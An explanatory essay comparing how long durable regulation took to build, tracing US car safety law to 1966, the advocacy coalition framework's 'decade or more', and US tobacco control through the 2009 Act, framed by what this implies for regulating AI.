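# How long lasting regulation took to build: tobacco, cars, acid rain, finance and data protection, compared with AI

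## What counts as a lasting regulatory regime, and when does the count of years start?

Regulation means legally binding duties on companies or people, with a public body that can enforce them. It tends to arrive after the product or practice it governs, often long after. Americans drove cars for about seventy years before Congress gave a federal agency the power to set safety standards for them. Cigarettes, coal-fired power stations, banks and the trade in personal data have comparable histories. Historians have written up most of these in detail, but the durations are hard to compare because different writers begin and end the count at different events.

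The counts of years matter for artificial intelligence because some forecasters expect transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, within a few years. This view is called "short timelines". If it is right, and if lasting regulation takes as long to build for AI as it did for cars or cigarettes, most of the change will happen before that regulation is in place.

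American car safety law shows how much the count of years depends on the start date. President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) dates the opening of Senate hearings under Abraham Ribicoff to March 1965. The subcommittee questioned 46 witnesses over twelve months, and the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) traces the Senate bill directly to that work. A popular version of the story starts later, with the lawyer Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on the car industry published eight months after the hearings opened and ten months before the law was signed. The count could also start in April 1959, when Nader and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later an assistant secretary of labor, both argued for safer car design in magazine articles.

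The count could also start earlier. A House subcommittee opened hearings on traffic safety in July 1956. In May 1946, President Harry Truman told a conference that nobody could expect Congress and the federal government to "stand idly by" if the death toll went unchecked, a remark that set the theme for the Federal Highway Administration's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*. *Motor Vehicle Safety* recounts that in the 1930s Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who was seeing more and more facial injuries from crashes, was already pressing manufacturers to fit seat belts.

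| Starting point | Date | Time to the Act of September 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Straith presses car makers to fit seat belts | 1930s | 27 to 36 years |
| Truman's warning | May 1946 | 20 years |
| House subcommittee opens hearings | July 1956 | 10 years |
| Articles by Moynihan and Nader | April 1959 | 7 years |
| Ribicoff's Senate hearings open | March 1965 | 17 months |
| Nader's book | November 1965 | 10 months |

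None of these figures is wrong. *Public Policy Models in Deep Time* (Barke and Gurley, 2014) distinguishes policy time, the period during which a problem exists, from political time, the period during which institutions attend to it. For example, car dashboards were already causing facial injuries in the 1930s, when Congress was occupied with other issues. Political time is harder to date because an issue can develop with little notice, gain attention and then lose it again. Barke and Gurley call anything under about four years "near" time, four to twenty years "medium" and anything longer "deep". Car safety falls into all three categories, depending on which row of the table one uses.

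### The five milestones

Dating every history by the same five events removes some, but not all, of this freedom. The main count runs from organised demand to a comprehensive regime. The other events show what happened before, during and after that period.

The first warning is the first credible public evidence or official statement that the harm exists. Its date depends on how the harm is described. People already knew that cars killed people when Straith, a surgeon, argued that a car could protect its occupants and did not. A reader who wants systematic evidence might date the warning to the work of Hugh De Haven, who founded a research project on injuries in aircraft crashes in 1942 and a second one on cars in 1953, according to *Safety in accidents*, a history of that work. The definition also leaves out what an industry knew privately. Nader, for example, alleged that insurers had understood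 for years how unsafe car design was.

Organised demand is the first sustained campaign, official report or series of hearings that calls for binding rules. This excludes Back the Attack on Traffic Accidents, a large, well-organised national campaign launched in late 1956 by the National Safety Council, a private safety body. The Federal Highway Administration's *Maintaining the Focus* (2024) describes governors, the Post Office and the armed forces all signing up, but the campaign was for stricter policing and better-taught drivers, and it put no duty on car makers.

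The House hearings of 1956 are harder to classify. The resolution behind them concerned what the federal government might do about accidents. But in its first report, in January 1957, the subcommittee declined to recommend any federal regulatory law and warned only that demand for one would grow if the states kept lagging. That makes 1956 a lenient starting date. A strict count would start with Ribicoff in 1965 and give a year and a half instead of ten years. Both dates are defensible, so a range is better than either. With either date, the milestone excludes lone advocates, even those who were early and right.

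A first binding rule is the first legally enforceable duty aimed at the harm, however narrow. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Automobile seat belt standards* (1962) records an August hearing on a bill that would have required seat belts sold across state lines to meet safety standards. Such a rule governs the quality of the belt but does not require anyone to put one in a car. This milestone therefore marks when a legislature accepts that it may regulate the harm, and is a poor measure of how many people the rule protects.

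A comprehensive regime is a law that covers the main harm across the jurisdiction and gives a public body power to enforce it. The 1966 Act qualifies because it covered every new car, domestic or imported, and set up an agency to write and enforce the standards. The definition is based on reach rather than quality because quality is much harder to date. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a survey of gaps in research on AI governance, found no agreed definition of "adequate" regulation in that field, and observed that the main indexes count laws and strategies without measuring what they achieve. The question remains unsettled in older fields too. Half a century after the Act, Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, reported that the safety agency's own research attributed much of the fall in road death rates to factors other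 than safety technology.

The last test, durability, requires that the regime has been in force for ten years and has kept its core duties through a change of governing party. The 1966 Act met it, as Republicans took the White House in January 1969 and the Act turned ten in September 1976. The test cannot detect a law that stays in force but is used less and less. Mashaw and Harfst, two legal scholars who have followed the agency since the 1980s, describe an "Ice Age of Rulemaking" from about 1986 to 2002, when the agency imposed few new standards and relied on recalling defective cars, while the statute stayed "facially intact". The law professor Cary Coglianese disagreed, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that claims of a slowdown in rulemaking did not hold up under empirical scrutiny. Mashaw and Harfst reply that government-wide statistics are a poor guide to what one agency did, and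 for this agency their detailed record is the better evidence.

The ten years used to confirm that a regime has lasted are not included in the count, which for car safety stops in 1966, not 1976. The drawback of this test is that no law that came into force after December 2016 can have passed it yet, including the European Union's AI Act. Such a law is a censored case, meaning that it is still unfinished when the count stops and gives only a minimum duration.

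### Statute, rule and compliance

Even the phrase "the law took effect" can refer to three different events. The 1966 Act gave the government until the end of January 1968 to issue standards for new vehicles, but did not itself require seat belts. One of those standards made belts compulsory equipment from 1968. No state required people to wear them until New York did in 1984, eighteen years after the Act. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* cites an estimate that the extra belt use resulting from such laws saves 10,000 lives a year in the United States, so a count that stops at the Act stops well before much of the benefit arrived.

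The gaps have ordinary causes. Legislators seldom know enough to write a crash standard themselves, so they give the job to an agency, which must gather evidence and defend the result. Car makers could challenge a standard in court before it took effect, and Mashaw and Harfst trace the agency's first retreat from rulemaking largely to its defeats in such cases. Factories need time to retool. Old cars stay on the road for years after new ones improve, and drivers can choose not to wear their seat belts.

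Industry practice can also come before the legal requirement. A growing number of manufacturers fitted seat belts as standard equipment in the 1950s, a decade before they were required to. And since about 2000, on Mashaw and Harfst's reading, the agency has mostly required equipment that the industry was already putting into new cars or planning to. A fair comparison has to use the same layer in every field. Comparing the date of a tobacco statute with the date of actual compliance on car safety would produce a spurious difference of many years.

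### Regulatory lag and regulatory delay

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology or harm appearing and binding rules that respond to it. Regulatory delay is the time that makers of a working technology wait for a regulator or legislature to permit it. A drug company with an effective new medicine faces delay because it cannot sell the drug before approval. Car makers in the 1930s faced no delay, but the public lived with the harm from cars until binding rules arrived.

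Whether innovators wait for the law or the law lags behind them depends mostly on the default. Innovators wait if the law forbids whatever it has not approved. If it allows whatever it has not forbidden, the rules come later or not at all. Software, including AI, has mostly been allowed by default. A single statute can shorten both the delay and the lag. Most American states neither banned nor authorised self-driving cars when Google's test fleet covered its first 100,000 miles, before the company announced the project in 2010. Nevada passed the first state law on the subject in 2011, with Google's encouragement. The law shortened the delay by giving the cars a legal footing, and the lag by requiring the state's motor vehicle department to write conditions for them.

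The choice of start date also affects measurements of how quickly governments respond. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and gets about 120 days for Italy's first action against it, 258 for China's rules on generative AI, 334 for President Biden's executive order and 373 for the EU's AI Act. Italy was fast because its regulator used existing powers under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The figure for the AI Act is nearly meaningless as a measure of speed, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and day 373 marks the political deal of December 2023, eight months before the Act entered into force. The Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

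A long lag is not always a failure. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, divides the old complaint that law falls behind technology into four problems: a new activity may need a special law, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, the rule may cover too much or too little, or the original reason for it may have gone. A court or an agency can often deal with the last three without a new statute. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the law should not try to keep up with technology at all, because legislators forecast it badly and early statutes invite capture by the regulated industry. It argues that judges adapting general law case by case would do better.

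Car safety offers evidence both for and against that argument. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 14.7 in 1937 to 6.4 in 1956, with no federal vehicle standards in force. But courts could apply ordinary liability law throughout, and Johnson still expected 50,000 road deaths in 1966. Whether the lag was too long depends on how much harm an earlier law would have prevented, which the count of years doesn't measure.

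### Why these five fields

Tobacco, cars, acid rain, finance and data protection are worth comparing with AI because each had an organised industry with money at stake and involved disputed science or technical detail that legislators found hard to judge. Each also left a long public record, which is needed to date the milestones reliably.

Car safety shows how organised an industry could be. In June 1957 Harlow Curtice, president of General Motors and chairman of the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, complained to the National Safety Council's board about critics who wanted radical changes in car design, "with the government perhaps as chief engineer". He thought the driver was the real key to the problem.

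These five contested fields were hand-picked, so they leave out harms that governments dealt with quickly and quietly, as well as harms they never regulated. Aviation, for example, followed a different course. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, twenty-three years after the Wright brothers' first flight, at the urging of industry leaders who thought the aeroplane could not succeed commercially without federal safety rules. The five cases can show how long such fights have lasted and where the years went, but not how long regulation takes on average or how likely the next law is to take as long.

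## What does the advocacy coalition framework mean by "a decade or more"?

The advocacy coalition framework (ACF) is a theory of how policy changes during long disputes, such as the one over who should be responsible for the safety of American cars. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s, partly because they thought researchers were studying policies over too short a period. It has been widely used since. Wellstead (2017), in *Plus ça change, plus c’est la même chose*, analysed 737 peer-reviewed publications that cite Sabatier’s 1988 paper introducing the framework.

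The phrase "a decade or more" recurs throughout this literature, including in the title of a chapter by Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith (1993), *Policy Change Over A Decade or More*. Sabatier and his colleagues used the ten years in three ways: as advice on how long to study a policy, as the minimum length of most policy cycles, and as the period over which the sides in a dispute stay much the same. They did not mean it as an estimate of how long a new law takes, though it is easy to read that way.

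### Coalitions and their beliefs

The framework's unit of study is the policy subsystem, the people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework* (2012), count officials, companies, campaigners, scientists and journalists among them. Older American studies focused on an "iron triangle" of legislative committees, interest groups and government agencies. Subsystems also nest and overlap. For example, local water policy is part of regional and national water policy and affects local transport policy.

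Nobody in a subsystem can weigh all the evidence, so people filter it through what they already believe. The framework sorts these beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs concern general values, such as how much individual liberty matters relative to public safety. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, such as whether government or the market should control air pollution. Secondary beliefs concern narrower questions, such as whether the national limit for ozone should be 0.10 or 0.08 parts per million.

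An advocacy coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. Some coalitions draw up joint plans, while others do little more than exchange information. Researchers usually find between one and five coalitions in a subsystem, and sometimes one dominates for long periods because its opponents are disorganised or absent. According to the framework, members will give up secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in the policy core. They also tend to exaggerate the power and malice of their opponents, a tendency known as the "devil shift". Policy brokers, who can come from any kind of organisation, mainly try to keep the conflict within bounds and find a reasonable settlement.

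In the advocacy coalition framework, a policy is the winning side's beliefs written into rules. A change is major if it alters the policy core of those beliefs, and minor if it alters secondary aspects. The 1966 car safety Act would count as major, and a rule on the quality of seat belts as minor. A first binding rule can therefore leave the policy core unchanged.

### Three uses of the ten years

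Weible and Nohrstedt advise researchers to look at periods of ten years or more, long enough to evaluate a decision, see the political reaction and find out whether anyone has learned from it. Sabatier had already given three reasons for studies of this length in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process* (1991).

One reason for the long period was that early evaluations misjudge programmes. Many implementation studies had covered only three or four years and reached premature verdicts, while assessments made after about a decade were fairer. Someone evaluating the 1966 Act after four years would have found seat belts in new cars but no state that required people to wear them.

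Sabatier's next reason was that research changes minds slowly. A single study rarely sways a major decision. More often, findings accumulate until officials see a problem or its causes differently, which political scientists call "enlightenment". His example was economists' criticisms of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that regulated American airlines. These built up gradually and helped to dismantle a regulatory regime, so slow persuasion can work against regulation as well as for it.

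He also argued that the importance of a policy innovation becomes clear only over several decades, because researchers have to separate its effects from those of changing economic and social conditions.

Most of this concerns what an observer can know. A legislature can pass a law without waiting for a fair evaluation or a historical judgement of it. Slow persuasion can delay a law only if the law depends on research changing people's minds.

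In a 2007 passage that Barke and Gurley quote, Sabatier made the stronger claim that a decade is "the minimum duration of most policy cycles". His cycle starts when a problem emerges and ends when there is enough experience of implementation to judge the programme fairly. It begins before organised demand and ends well after a law has passed. A cycle would last ten years even if the legislature acted within one, if a fair verdict took another nine. In car safety the cycle would run from at least the 1930s into the 1970s, whereas the lenient count from organised demand to the Act is ten years.

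"Most" also allows for exceptions. Barke and Gurley observe that some policies go from identifying a problem through adoption and implementation within a single year or electoral cycle. At the other extreme, they say, the struggle over racial equality has taken centuries, with many failed attempts at legislation.

The framework's remaining use of the ten-year figure is in a hypothesis that allies and opponents stay much the same for "a decade or so" when policy core beliefs are in dispute. Sabatier reported in 1991 that applications of the framework had so far confirmed this. Two decades later, Weible and Nohrstedt described mixed results, with stable coalitions in some studies and defections in others.

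Even perfectly stable coalitions would not determine how long a law takes to pass. Two coalitions might oppose each other for ten years, with the law passing in the second year and the losers spending the other eight trying to weaken it. A separate hypothesis comes closer to predicting delay: the core of a policy will not change much while the coalition that created it remains in power, unless a higher level of government imposes the change. But that delay could be shorter or longer than ten years, depending on who holds office and for how long.

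### Four paths to major change

In the early framework, major change required a shock from outside the subsystem. A 2007 revision widened this to four paths to major change, which might operate alone or in combination.

External events start outside the subsystem's subject or territory. Sabatier's examples for American air pollution policy after 1970 include changes in oil prices, the Republican election victories of 1980 and decisions in tax and energy policy. Internal events, such as scandals and policy failures, happen inside the subsystem. Whether an event is internal or external depends on the subsystem. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania was internal to American nuclear policy but external to Sweden's, which Nohrstedt has studied. The distinction matters because people assign blame more readily after an internal event.

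Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in beliefs or intentions that results from experience. Weible and Nohrstedt expect opponents to learn most from each other when conflict is moderate, because they attend to more pressing issues when there is little conflict and defend their positions when it is fierce. Good quantitative data help, as does a professional forum prestigious enough that both sides have to take part. Learning should also be easier about natural systems than about social ones, because natural systems do not change their behaviour to favour one side. Even if neither coalition changes its position, new evidence may persuade a broker.

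Evidence for these expectations is mixed. For instance, Larsen and colleagues found that opponents in Danish pharmacy policy learned about policy core matters, although under the framework only their secondary beliefs should have shifted.

The last path is a negotiated agreement, and the most important condition for starting talks is a "hurting stalemate". Both coalitions must find the present situation unacceptable, and neither can have another venue, such as a court or another level of government, where it could get what it wants. This condition may be hard to meet in a fight over a first law, because a company that profits from an unregulated product has little reason to find the present situation unacceptable. Campaigners would have to change that first, perhaps by winning lawsuits or getting states to pass conflicting rules.

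None of the four paths is sufficient for policy change. A disaster gives a coalition an opportunity, but the coalition needs resources to use it, such as legal authority, public support, information, money, people it can mobilise and skilful leaders. If the coalition in office keeps control of these after a shock, the policy can survive. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that the theory explains little about how a coalition turns an opportunity into a new policy. The theory also gives no timetable for any of the paths, and one would be hard to write without knowing how that step works.

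### What happened in the published cases

*Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications of the framework spanning nearly twenty years, and *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) reviewed another 161 from 2007 to 2014. The most relevant review here, *Policy Change* (Pierce, Peterson and Hicks, 2017), examined the 148 policy processes in the 67 articles from those years that dealt with policy change. The policy changed in 131 of these processes and did not change in 17. The detailed counts below come from Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of study notes on the article.

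| Path | Policy changes in which researchers identified it (of 131) | Cases in which it was the only path |
|---|---|---|
| External events | 78 (60%) | 20 |
| Learning | 73 (56%) | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 (31%) | 13 |
| Imposed by a higher jurisdiction | 20 (15%) | 2 |
| Internal events | 13 (10%) | 1 |

More than half of the changes (71) involved several paths, most often an external event together with learning. Researchers identified no path in eight cases. Of the 28 changes they classed as major, 18 involved external events, while 12 of the 20 minor ones involved learning. This is roughly what Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had expected, but the support is thin because researchers left the other 83 changes unclassified.

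The mix also varied by subject. Learning appeared in seven of nine public health cases and negotiation in eight of twelve in economics and finance, though these numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. Researchers identified a hurting stalemate in only 12 of the 41 negotiated changes, fewer than the theory would suggest.

These percentages don't measure a campaign's odds of success. Researchers tend to pick cases in which policy changed, and 131 changes against 17 failures is surely a far better record than reformers have in general. The table also lists what researchers looked for and found, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the event caused the change.

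The review's abstract gives no typical length for the cases, but some individual studies have dates in their titles, which give a rough idea. One on car pollution control covers 1963 to 1989, one on environmental policy at Lake Tahoe 1964 to 1985, and one on American foreign policy and the creation of Israel 1922 to 1944. A Swiss comparison pairs policy towards South Africa from 1968 to 1994 with policy towards Iraq in 1990 and 1991. Four of these five periods exceed twenty years. But researchers chose the periods, perhaps on the framework's advice, and a study designed to cover twenty years will cover twenty even if the decisive law passed in the third year. The lengths are therefore not evidence that policy needs decades to change.

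### Objections and replies

A long period of study makes the theory harder to test. Over twenty years there will almost always be a recession, a change of government or some new research that a historian can connect to a new law. With four paths to choose from, the claim that at least one of them is necessary becomes very hard to refute. *Policy Change* found related weaknesses in how scholars use the framework. Many of its concepts seldom appear in applications, and the review identifies threats to the validity of some central ones. Defenders can point to a long habit of self-criticism and revision, which Wellstead also notes. The 2007 revision made the theory more realistic, but it also made it harder to test.

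Another objection is that new subjects may not have settled coalitions yet. Sabatier and Anne Brasher called their Lake Tahoe study *From vague consensus to clearly differentiated coalitions*, which implies that the opposing sides took time to form. The framework does allow for a subsystem with one coalition or hardly any opposition, and its stability hypothesis applies only once policy core beliefs are in dispute. That is a fair reply, but it also means that the hypothesis predicts little about the early years of a new subject. Lawmaking might be quicker then than in the framework's usual cases, because there is no organised opposition, or slower, because nobody is pressing for a law.

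Sabatier acknowledged in 1991 that critics had questioned why the framework focused on beliefs and neglected interests. A manufacturer, for example, may fight a rule simply because it costs money, and stop once the cost falls. The framework makes some allowance for this in a later hypothesis that leaders of groups with material interests should be freer to change their stated positions than leaders of groups united by a cause. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2017), a teaching page from the International Public Policy Association, notes that some scholars now count shared interests, trust and resources among the things that hold coalitions together.

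Research on the framework has also given power less attention than learning. In *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023), the political scientist B. T. Heinmiller tries to correct this with the idea of a veto player, someone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The coalition defending the status quo can block major change as long as it controls at least one veto player. If it loses them all, major change becomes possible but not certain. This makes it easier to measure how long change takes, because a historian can usually date when a hostile committee chairman retired or a president changed sides. It also explains how the same two coalitions can be deadlocked for fifteen years and then produce a law within a year.

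Barke and Gurley doubt that researchers can always use the framework to tell in advance which values are stable. American attitudes to same-sex marriage and the legalisation of marijuana looked deeply rooted but changed surprisingly quickly. They also think the framework should directly address conflicts between political time and policy time.

### Two rival accounts of speed

Punctuated equilibrium theory, which Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in 1993, describes long periods of small adjustments and occasional bursts of major change. A small group of specialists controls an issue until an event changes how people see it, and other institutions then take it up. Baumgartner and Jones argue that dramatic changes happen regularly in American politics, even though most issues are routine most of the time. In welfare reform, for example, some states moved first and others copied them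 until local decisions added up to a national change. In this theory, the burst can be fast, but the quiet period before it has no set length.

John Kingdon's multiple streams theory, from 1984, focuses on how an issue gets onto the agenda. In this theory, problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. A major reform becomes possible during a "window of opportunity", when people recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and politicians see an advantage in approving it. Barke and Gurley report that Kingdon's examples, and most later applications, involve episodes of a few years at most. These episodes are much shorter than the ACF's decade mostly because the two theories cover different stretches of the same history. The seventeen months between Ribicoff's hearings and the 1966 Act would fit inside one of Kingdon's windows, while the ACF would also include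 the earlier decades of argument.

Sabatier thought Kingdon had portrayed policy experts as too apolitical, since many are advocates who shape a proposal long before a policy window opens. He also wanted more attention to the agencies and courts that carry out a reform after it passes.

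## Why did US tobacco control take more than four decades?

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published an expert committee's finding that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress did not give a federal agency general power over cigarettes until June 2009, 45 years later. Between 1965 and 1992 it passed six laws on tobacco and health, but they required little of the companies, and some made stronger rules harder to write.

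State legislatures had been much bolder early in the twentieth century, when fifteen states banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union led much of the campaign, on moral as well as medical grounds, though the bans' supporters knew little about lung cancer, which was still rare. The bans were easy to evade. The Surgeon General's *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States* describes shopkeepers who sold overpriced matches and gave the cigarettes away with them. Then cigarettes became part of soldiers' rations during the First World War, and in 1927 Kansas became the last state to repeal its ban.

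### Evidence and manufactured doubt

The modern history starts in 1950, when Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, published case-control studies of lung cancer. They asked lung cancer patients and comparable people without the disease about their past, and found that the patients had smoked much more. Critics questioned this method, so researchers also followed large groups of people to see who died. In June 1954 the American Cancer Society announced results for 180,000 older men. Heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar men who did not smoke.

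According to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), the heads of the major tobacco companies met in December 1953 and agreed on a joint strategy, with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They set up a company-funded research committee, advertised their commitment to public health in newspapers across the country, and hired a well-known scientist, Clarence Cook Little, to express scepticism. Their main argument was that statistics alone could not prove cause and effect. This argument was effective partly because some independent scientists also wanted a randomised trial or a known biological mechanism before they would call smoking a cause.

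Many smokers were persuaded to doubt the link between smoking and cancer, and in a 1966 government survey more than 60% of smokers agreed that it was "not yet proved". Many magazines depended on cigarette advertising, which gave them a reason to avoid the subject. One study found that magazines with an average amount of this advertising were 38% less likely to run stories on smoking and health than magazines that took none.

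Doubt explains only part of the delay. Surgeon General Leroy Burney accepted the evidence in 1957, and in 1959 he called smoking the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer, but he still saw no reason to regulate. He published these statements in medical journals and told Congress that the Public Health Service should not "put stickers on cigarettes". He thought its job was to supply facts to state health agencies.

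In 1961 the American Lung Association and others urged President John F. Kennedy to set up a commission on smoking. Surgeon General Luther Terry chose ten experts from a list of about 150, after letting the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, strike off names. This made it hard for the companies to complain later that he had stacked the panel. The committee drew on more than 7,000 articles, according to the CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. Its 1964 report called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not specify any, so it placed no duty on anyone. Terry had planned a second phase to recommend measures, but it never fully materialised.

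### The warning label that blocked other warnings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted first, proposing strict limits in January 1964 on what cigarette advertisements could say or imply about health. Congress intervened with the *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965), which required every pack to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". A company that left them off faced a fine of up to $10,000.

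In return, the companies gained protection from further warning requirements. Section 5 of the Act barred any other compulsory health statement on the pack, with no end date, and any in advertisements until 1 July 1969. This stopped the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements for three and a half years after the Act took effect. Congress stated that one purpose of the Act was to protect commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with informing the public. Observers at the time thought the industry had accepted the label in exchange for a halt to regulation. Historians later found that it had also used its connections in government to keep the bill and the label's wording weak.

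In television, even a real restriction could help the industry. In 1967 John Banzhaf, a consumer lawyer, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that its Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to air both sides of a controversy, applied to cigarette commercials. Stations that ran the commercials had to give free time to antismoking messages, and the three big networks aired 1,300 of these messages in 1968. Consumption fell from 4,197 cigarettes per adult in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970, and the messages may have contributed.

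Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. Broadcasters no longer had to carry replies to the commercials, and consumption rose after the replies ended. The five largest companies raised their spending on magazine advertisements from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. The Act that banned the commercials also strengthened the warning on packs, but it prevented states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this clause also blocked lawsuits in which smokers claimed that advertisements should have carried better warnings.

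The early laws used up political energy and also took powers away from the states and agencies most likely to go further. The same bargain has come up again in arguments over state AI laws.

### No agency with authority

In the 1970s Congress exempted tobacco from several broad safety laws. *Selected Actions of the U.S. Government Regarding the Regulation of Tobacco Sales*, a federal list, shows exemptions in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The American Public Health Association had petitioned the product safety commission to limit the tar in a cigarette to 21 milligrams. Congress responded in 1976 by amending the law on hazardous substances to exclude tobacco.

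The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said for decades that it could act against cigarettes only when a seller made medical claims. In 1959, for example, it acted against Trim cigarettes, a brand sold as a slimming aid. Federal health officials did not ask for broader authority. When bills to give the FDA authority over smoking came before Congress in 1964, the health secretary, Anthony Celebrezze, warned that the bills might outlaw cigarettes.

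Members of Congress from tobacco-growing states also had unusual power over which bills reached a vote. Congress long awarded committee chairs by seniority, and southern members often held their seats for decades, so they often became chairmen and could block bills. Their influence extended to the American Medical Association, which opposed compulsory warning labels in 1964. Historians attribute its caution partly to its need for southern allies against Medicare, the planned public health insurance for older people. As late as 1995, Thomas Bliley, whose district in Richmond, Virginia, contained a huge Philip Morris factory, became chair of the House Commerce Committee.

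### Local bans and other people's smoke

Federal law stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette packs and advertisements, but they could still decide where people could smoke, and campaigners made use of this. From the early 1970s, groups such as Group Against Smoking Pollution argued for the rights of nonsmokers, who had not chosen the risk. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, Minnesota required no-smoking areas in buildings open to the public in 1975, and Berkeley, California, passed the first city ordinance on smoking in restaurants in 1977.

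Legislators passed these rules before there was strong evidence that secondhand smoke was dangerous, mostly because many voters found smoke unpleasant and thought it unfair to make others breathe it. In a 1972 report, the Surgeon General had called the health risks unknown. The first major studies linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer appeared in 1981, and the industry attacked them much as it had attacked the earlier research. The movement grew even faster after the Surgeon General confirmed the harm in 1986. The number of communities with smoking restrictions almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300.

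Smoking restrictions on aircraft followed the same course. In 1973 the Civil Aeronautics Board ordered airlines to seat smokers and nonsmokers separately. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1987, and in 1989 extended the ban to flights of up to six hours, which covered nearly all domestic flights. These rules applied to passengers and airlines and did not require cigarette makers to change their product.

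### Lawsuits, leaked documents and a divided industry

Smokers had been suing tobacco companies for decades and losing. Juries tended to think that people who smoked had accepted the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The companies' usual defence was less useful against a state, which had not accepted the risk of smoking. By 1998 almost every other state had followed.

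The lawsuits also made industry documents public. An employee of a law firm that worked for the industry leaked some, and in 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published articles based on papers from the company Brown & Williamson. The papers indicated that the industry had long known that smoking was harmful and nicotine addictive. A year earlier, seven tobacco chief executives had sworn to a House committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A case brought by Minnesota and a health insurer then led to the release of millions of pages. The industry could no longer credibly claim to be debating the science honestly. In a March 1997 poll, 92% of respondents thought the companies knew that smoking caused cancer.

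By then the companies had stopped acting together. The *Chronology of Significant Developments Related to Smoking and Health* records that Liggett, the smallest of the five major manufacturers, offered to settle a large class action in 1996 and settled with 22 states in 1997. Even Bliley's committee put 843 sensitive Liggett documents on its website.

In November 1998 the remaining large companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, having already settled with the other four. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards, stop putting brand names on merchandise and limit sponsorship. The agreement came out of a "hurting stalemate", in which the companies could no longer tolerate the existing situation because nearly every state was suing them. But as a contract, the settlement bound only the companies that signed it. It gave no government agency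 power over the cigarette itself and did not require states to spend the money on reducing smoking, and most spent it on other things.

### The FDA's first attempt, and the 2009 Act

The FDA, under its commissioner David Kessler, had meanwhile reversed its view of its own powers and decided that nicotine was a drug and a cigarette a device for delivering it. Its August 1996 rule prohibited sales to anyone under 18, required shops to check the identification of buyers under 27, and banned vending machines except in adult-only places. It also limited most print advertising to black text on white. The tobacco companies sued, and a district judge let only the ban on sales to minors take effect while the case continued.

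In June 1997 the industry and a large group of state attorneys general proposed a national settlement. According to the Surgeon General's report of 2000, it depended on new legislation confirming the FDA's authority. The Senate bill to carry out the settlement failed in June 1998. If it had passed, the United States could have had comprehensive tobacco regulation eleven years earlier.

The Supreme Court struck down the FDA's rule in March 2000 by five votes to four. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, O'Connor (2000) reasoned for the majority that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes if they counted as devices, because the law required devices to be reasonably safe and the FDA had found tobacco unsafe. But Congress had passed six laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would remain on sale, and one stated aim of the 1965 Act was to protect commerce.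 The majority concluded that Congress could not have meant the FDA to have the power to regulate tobacco.

The ruling made the drawbacks of the early laws much clearer. The 1965 labeling law had blocked better labels at the time, and 35 years later it helped defeat a rule on a different subject, sales to teenagers.

Now only Congress could act, and it took another nine years. President Bill Clinton asked for a law at once, but Senate majority leader Trent Lott told reporters he saw no need for FDA regulation, according to CancerNetwork. Opposition weakened in stages. Philip Morris had offered Congress milder restrictions in 1996 to keep the FDA out, but it came to support FDA regulation in the 2000s. Its rival R.J. Reynolds still opposed it, and competitors suspected that advertising limits would favor Philip Morris because it had the best-known brand. In 2004 Congress bought out the growers'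 production quotas, which gave farmers less reason to side with the manufacturers against regulation. The House passed a bill in 2008 despite a veto threat from President George W. Bush. President Barack Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009.

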